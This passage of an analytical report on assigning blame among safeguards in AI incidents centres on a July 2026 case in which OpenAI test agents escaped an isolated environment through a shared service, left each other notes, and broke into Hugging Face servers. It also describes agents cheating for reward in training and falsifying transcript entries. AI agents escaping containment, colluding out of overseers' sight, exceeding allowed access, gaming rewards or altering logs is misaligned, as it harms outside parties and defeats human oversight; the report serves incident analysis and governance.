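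The best-known rule for dividing a joint result is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. To apply it to an incident, an investigator imagines that every safeguard works at first and that they then fail one at a time. The safeguard whose failure starts the leak gets all the blame for that order. Its share is its average over every possible order. For two safeguards, A and B, the share of A is:

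½ × [leak(A failed) − leak(neither failed)] + ½ × [leak(both failed) − leak(B failed)]

Here "leak" is 1 if the leak happens and 0 if it doesn't. If either safeguard alone would have prevented the leak, as with the filter and the agent's refusal training, the leak happens only when both fail. Each safeguard's share is then ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½. If preventing the leak required both safeguards, as with the two scanners, one failure is enough to cause it. Each safeguard's share is then ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½.

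| | Filter and agent | Two scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Failure that starts the leak | The later one | The earlier one |
| Shapley share of each | ½ | ½ |
| Degree of responsibility of each | 1 | ½ |
| Interaction: leak(both) − leak(A) − leak(B) + leak(neither) | +1 | −1 |
| Repairs needed | Either one | Both |

The cases have identical shares but need different repairs. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility distinguishes the cases, and so does the interaction figure, which is calculated the same way as the 54 for the replays. An investigator who reports shares should also report the interaction.

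Shapley shares can mislead even when the safeguards are in layers. In the replays with 80 leaks, the two repairs together prevented 78. The rule assigns 45 of these to the filter and 33 to the agent, or 58% and 42%. A manager might conclude that retraining the agent alone would prevent only 42% of the leaks, when it would prevent 75%.

The shares also depend on how many causes the investigator lists. If a limit on access would have prevented the leak too, the filter, the agent and the missing limit get a third each. The filter's share falls from a half to a third, although nothing about the filter has changed. A filter company could therefore reduce its apparent responsibility by pointing out more things that other people might have done to prevent the leak.

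Shares may still be useful for dividing a cost, such as compensation for the customer. The retailer, the filter's maker and the model's developer could agree on Shapley's rule because it treats them symmetrically. But the engineers shouldn't use it to choose a repair.

### Hindsight and blame

After an accident, it is easy to blame the last person who could have prevented it. Behind Human Error's *Hindsight Bias* reports that people typically attribute more than 70% of critical incidents in large, complex systems to human error. According to Reason, they do this partly because blaming a person is emotionally satisfying, legally convenient and useful to managers who want to protect the institution from blame. Yet Reason also cites a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless.

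The operators at Moerdijk added heat when the reactor was already too hot, and they did not respond to alarms. This looks careless in hindsight, but nobody had trained them for a restart, they expected alarms during one, and their displays didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. An investigator who finds that an employee at the retailer released the flagged email should also find out what the alert looked like, how many other alerts arrived that day and how many of those were false.

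Naming a safeguard instead of a person removes some of this pressure, because investigators can say that a filter failed without ending anyone's career. But it can also create a new scapegoat, since the retailer might prefer to blame the filter's maker rather than its own decision to give the agent every customer's record. Peerally and colleagues describe the opposite problem in hospitals, where investigators often can't make a supplier change anything, so they assign responsibility to the hospital. In the retailer's case, that would mean blaming whatever its own engineers can change and leaving out the model's developer.

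People can still be held accountable when an investigation assigns no blame. Mui and colleagues want every review to end with a corrective action, a named owner and a deadline. Peerally and colleagues want clearer boundaries between the bodies that investigate to learn and the regulators and courts that deal with misconduct. If a customer's lawyer could use a rating of "probable" as an admission of liability, the retailer's staff would have a reason to answer "unknown" whenever they could.

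### Choosing a repair

Naming one safeguard can still be useful if repairing it alone would have prevented the harm, somebody can repair it, and the repair would also stop other incidents. The retailer's filter may meet all three conditions. Neither scanner meets the first condition on its own, so the investigator should name the two together. A rule that blocks only the attacker's exact email does not meet the third condition.

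Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming no matter how many of them people swat. He recommends better defences and draining the swamp where the mosquitoes breed. For the retailer, draining the swamp might mean hiring more security staff, which could take a year, while a better filter might be available this week. The retailer can install the filter first, as long as the investigation continues afterwards.

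The safeguard to repair need not be the most obvious cause. Rothman and Greenland mention phenylketonuria, which many people consider purely genetic. A suitable diet can prevent the intellectual disability it causes without changing the genes. The most obvious cause of the retailer's leak is the attacker, whom the retailer can't change, and an investigator using the form might give the highest score to the filter. But limiting which records the agent could open would have prevented the leak without changing the attacker or the filter.

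## A real case: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The retailer's engineers can examine their own filter, logs and agent, but most people who want to judge a real incident have only what the companies involved choose to publish. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of how well the drug-safety approach works under those conditions, because an unusual amount of information about it is public.

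OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can also use, and the other was an internal research model. The models ran as agents in a test environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, these agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to pass the test.

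Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. It discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

### What happened to each safeguard

OpenAI's account covers several protections. The table assigns each to one of the kinds of failure described earlier.

| Safeguard | What happened | Kind of failure |
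|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the test environment | Agents got round it through unknown flaws in a shared software service | Evaded |
| Production filters that block dangerous hacking requests | OpenAI turned them off to measure the models' full ability | Switched off |
| Production instructions and automatic review of risky actions | OpenAI didn't include them in the test | Absent |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | OpenAI used it mainly on internal coding agents and did not run it on this test | Out of reach |
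| Security alert on 27 June | Staff investigated and let the evaluation continue | Ignored |

Some of these labels are debatable. The isolation blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then evaded it through the shared service. But the isolation was also supposed to separate the agents from one another. Since May, agents had been leaving notes for each other in the shared service, at first using only the access that OpenAI had given them. This part of the isolation was out of reach rather than evaded, because the messages travelled through a service the agents were allowed to use.

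"Ignored" is slightly unfair to the staff who received the alert on 27 June, because they traced the activity to agents that were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Since the alert itself worked, the repair has to change how staff decide what to do after an alert.

There were other warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and had also seen cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, repaired it and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand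 its importance.

### What OpenAI says would have happened

OpenAI makes three claims about safeguards that were missing from the test. It says its current reasoning monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, and its automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It also says its production instructions can cut the tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of the level in the test set-up.

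OpenAI ran the tests behind these claims itself. It calls the experiments on instructions and automatic review "preliminary" and gives no dates for any of the tests. On 20 July it linked its agents to the break-in, and on 26 August it published its report, so the tests probably took place between 9 and 46 days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

**Reasoning monitoring** software reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task, and alerts staff to signs of trouble. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) describes the claim as based on retrospective testing. OpenAI tested the August version of its monitoring, which it had expanded in response to the incident, so the test had the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the monitor raises false alarms.

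Staff might not have acted on an early alert. They let the evaluation continue after the 27 June alert and restarted the tests two days after the 5 July alert. When another alert came on 19 July, they blocked the evaluation by the next day, but by then Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. A day's warning might have been enough if staff had responded that quickly. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, which would make an early alert more useful.

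OpenAI wrote a new test that measures how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. It used the test to compare the simple instructions it gives research models with the instructions and surrounding software in its products. OpenAI says the tendency "can" fall by more than 99% with the product set-up, which may describe the best result rather than the average. It attributes the reduction to ChatGPT's set-up in one place and to that of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

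OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested either. It had locked away the research model's files by 23 July and stopped running it by 25 July, so the experiments may well have used a different model. Outsiders would have trouble repeating the comparison. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt the agents received.

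Greatly reducing each agent's chance of breaking out can also leave a substantial overall risk when there are many agents. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of breaking out, so about 100 will. If better instructions reduce the chance to 0.01% and the agents act independently, the expected number falls to 1, but there is still a 63% chance that at least one breaks out. The agents at OpenAI also shared what they found, so one success could help many others. But with better instructions, far fewer agents would have been looking for a way out, and they might never have found one another.

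**Automatic review** uses a second model to check actions that need special permission. The model either blocks them or asks a person to confirm them. OpenAI ran this system on recordings of agents involved in the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every recording tested. OpenAI doesn't give the number of recordings or the rate of false alarms.

Flagging most of the dangerous actions could be enough. If the reviewer catches 60% of them and an agent takes five, the chance of missing all five is about 1%, assuming the misses are independent. But we can't tell from a recording what an agent would have done after a block. These agents were unusually persistent, and some would probably have tried something else.

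No outsider has publicly confirmed any of the three claims. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its "key findings", but does not say whether they checked these claims.

### A category for each safeguard

The ratings below adapt the WHO-UMC categories. They are this report's own judgements, based on public documents, and no investigator or regulator has endorsed them. Each is a judgement of whether the safeguard's failure or absence caused the break-in, compared with the alternative in the second column.

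| Safeguard | Compared with | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Isolation that worked as specified | Certain | Agents could not have attacked Hugging Face without getting out |
| Production filters | The same test with the filters on | Probable | OpenAI reports that they would have flagged the models' answers as unsafe |
| Production instructions | The same test with those instructions | Conditional | The reported effect is large, but the model and the detailed results are unpublished |
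| Automatic review | The same test with review on | Conditional | Nobody has published how many recordings OpenAI tested or how agents respond to a block |
| Reasoning monitoring | The August version, with the response rules of early July | Possible | It would probably have alerted staff, but they had let testing go on after earlier alerts |
| Response to the 27 June alert | Stopping that evaluation run | Possible | The break-in came after a later restart, but a full review in June might have prevented it |

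A rating of "certain" is little help in deciding how to repair the isolation, because any isolation that worked would have prevented the attack. If the comparison were instead the same environment with one flaw repaired, the rating would be only "possible". OpenAI in effect tried such a repair on 6 July, when it rebuilt the shared service and blocked the route that agents had used to take control of it. In drug-safety terms, the dechallenge failed, because agents were back on the internet within two days and later used a different flaw in the service to get past the network controls.

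The rating for the filters needs caution for a different reason, because the test asked agents to exploit software flaws and a filter that blocks hacking would have blocked the test. Leaving the filters on would probably have prevented the break-in by keeping OpenAI from testing how well its models could hack. Under McGrath's rule, the filters' absence counts as a cause only if some standard required them during such a test. OpenAI's own practice was to remove them. A critic could reply that a company should have to show that its other protections are strong enough before it removes the filters.

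The two "conditional" ratings are due to missing information that OpenAI probably has. If it published the full results, an assessor might raise both to "probable". The rating for reasoning monitoring depends more on how people respond. If the comparison included the new 30-minute rule, "probable" would be reasonable there too.

### A rare combination, a fault in training or a bad decision?

OpenAI, its critics and the state of California disagree less about what happened than about how to explain it.

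OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. It has some evidence for the role of impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also used the message board more when OpenAI let them work longer.

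It is less clear that the combination was rare. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. In its lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI admitted it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those cases may have been minor, and an attack this serious may still be rare.

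OpenAI also found faults in training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning from training and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. In one training run, agents became much more likely to share data with each other when they weren't supposed to.

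This explanation is plausible, since training is meant to make rewarded behaviour more common. But OpenAI's evidence is a trend in old records. A stronger test, which OpenAI has not reported, would be to train a similar model without those rewards and see whether it still broke out.

Singh objects to stories about agents "going rogue" because they treat the agents' autonomy as the cause and hide the company's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. Singh thinks the decisions to continue need the most scrutiny, and compares them with the decisions that led to the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers repeatedly judged the shuttle's technical problems to be manageable, until earlier decisions to proceed became reasons for accepting further problems. Similarly, people can easily treat a working service after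 a repair as proof that the whole evaluation is safe. Singh wants a safety team that can refuse to approve a restart, and a written record of the evidence behind each decision.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, a nonprofit law group has also sued, claiming that OpenAI knew its agents were running out of control without proper safeguards.

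A court has yet to decide these allegations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. This response answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of carelessness. If every lab has the problem, OpenAI had more reason to expect it. However, the state is judging foreseeability after the event, and the flaws the agents used were unknown beforehand.

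All three explanations could be right. Impossible tasks could have given the agents a reason to cheat, training could have made them more likely to try, and the decisions to continue could have given them more time. Each cause would need a different fix. The evidence about the company's decisions is the most direct, because OpenAI's report describes the alerts and what staff did about them. OpenAI had good reason to leave that out, so it is more believable than the claims that its newer safeguards would have worked.

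### What outside investigators could see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about how the agents behaved and reasoned. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards or of OpenAI's planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

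METR had already listed what a full investigation would need, as The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares that list with what METR had in this case.

| What METR recommends | What METR had in this case |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model that did most of the hacking |
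| Complete transcripts, or environments to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small part of the agent's activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Analysis of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over three visits |

The missing research model matters most for judging cause, because without it nobody can replay the incident with one safeguard restored. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but a company could keep such a model in a secure facility where approved investigators can run it.

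METR estimates that more than 7% of the transcripts contain entries that the agents deliberately falsified. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, and it saw no sign that agents had succeeded in deleting their records afterwards. But a capable agent may be able to alter the logs an investigator relies on, which a drug can't do to a patient's records, so developers need to store logs where agents can't reach them.

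The transcripts were so long that METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR warns that these agents made mistakes and that their biases probably influenced METR's impressions. It spot-checked their work but had to accept much of it on trust. A second analysis using a different developer's model would have been a useful check.

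METR's independence also had limits. It took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact anything that wasn't public. METR reports that, beyond what it notes in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

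The other parties also have interests. OpenAI benefits if customers believe its products have protections that the test lacked. California wants to win its case, and it accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by providing little more than public information and redacted messages. An assessor can't avoid using such sources, but should record who supplied each piece of evidence and what they stood to gain from it.

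Lawyers can at least help to preserve the records. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to keep everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The agents had first got out almost a month earlier.

### Who has to report an incident

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, that can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. GovAI's September 2026 policy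 brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold. New York has adopted the same definition.

The EU's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems: 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. A separate article requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the break-in. But GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

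The US government has started to ask developers for more disclosure of incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic disclosed in October that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website. A White House task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still deciding at the end of November how, when and what to report.

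GovAI makes seven recommendations. Governments should:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases;
4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent was responsible;
5. specify which data developers must keep;
6. try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly;
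7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these would have helped here. If reporting rules had covered near misses during testing, OpenAI might have had to tell a regulator about the compromised service in early July, before the tests restarted or soon afterwards. With better ways to identify agents, Hugging Face could have known whom to call. Data retention rules would help investigators most if they covered the model, its instructions and each safeguard's settings.

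Legal protection is harder to get right. It would make companies less afraid to report, but broad protection could shield them from the consequences of reckless decisions. One compromise would be to protect the act of reporting but leave companies liable for the harm.

### When the company and the reporter disagree

None of these rules provides for disagreement about which safeguard was to blame. Drug safety has a simple procedure for disagreements about cause. In a clinical trial, the doctor running the trial and the company sponsoring it can both judge whether the drug caused a harmful event. Under the international guideline ICH E2A, the event counts as a suspected reaction if either reasonably suspects the drug. EU rules forbid the company to downgrade the doctor's judgement. If the company disagrees, it has to send the regulator both opinions.

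This procedure determines what the regulator hears about, and the regulator can then make its own assessment. The procedure works partly because the doctor has examined the patient. Hugging Face is in a weaker position than the doctor. It saw the damage and could judge whether an AI agent had attacked it, but it did not see the safeguards inside OpenAI, so it could not judge whether reasoning monitoring would have stopped the attack.

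For AI incidents, the second opinion would therefore have to come from an outside evaluator with access to the developer's records. OpenAI might rate the lack of monitoring a "probable" cause because its retrospective test produced an early alert. The evaluator might choose "possible" because staff let the evaluation continue after the alert on 27 June. A regulator who received both ratings and the reasons for them would know to ask what the staff knew that day and why they let the evaluation continue.
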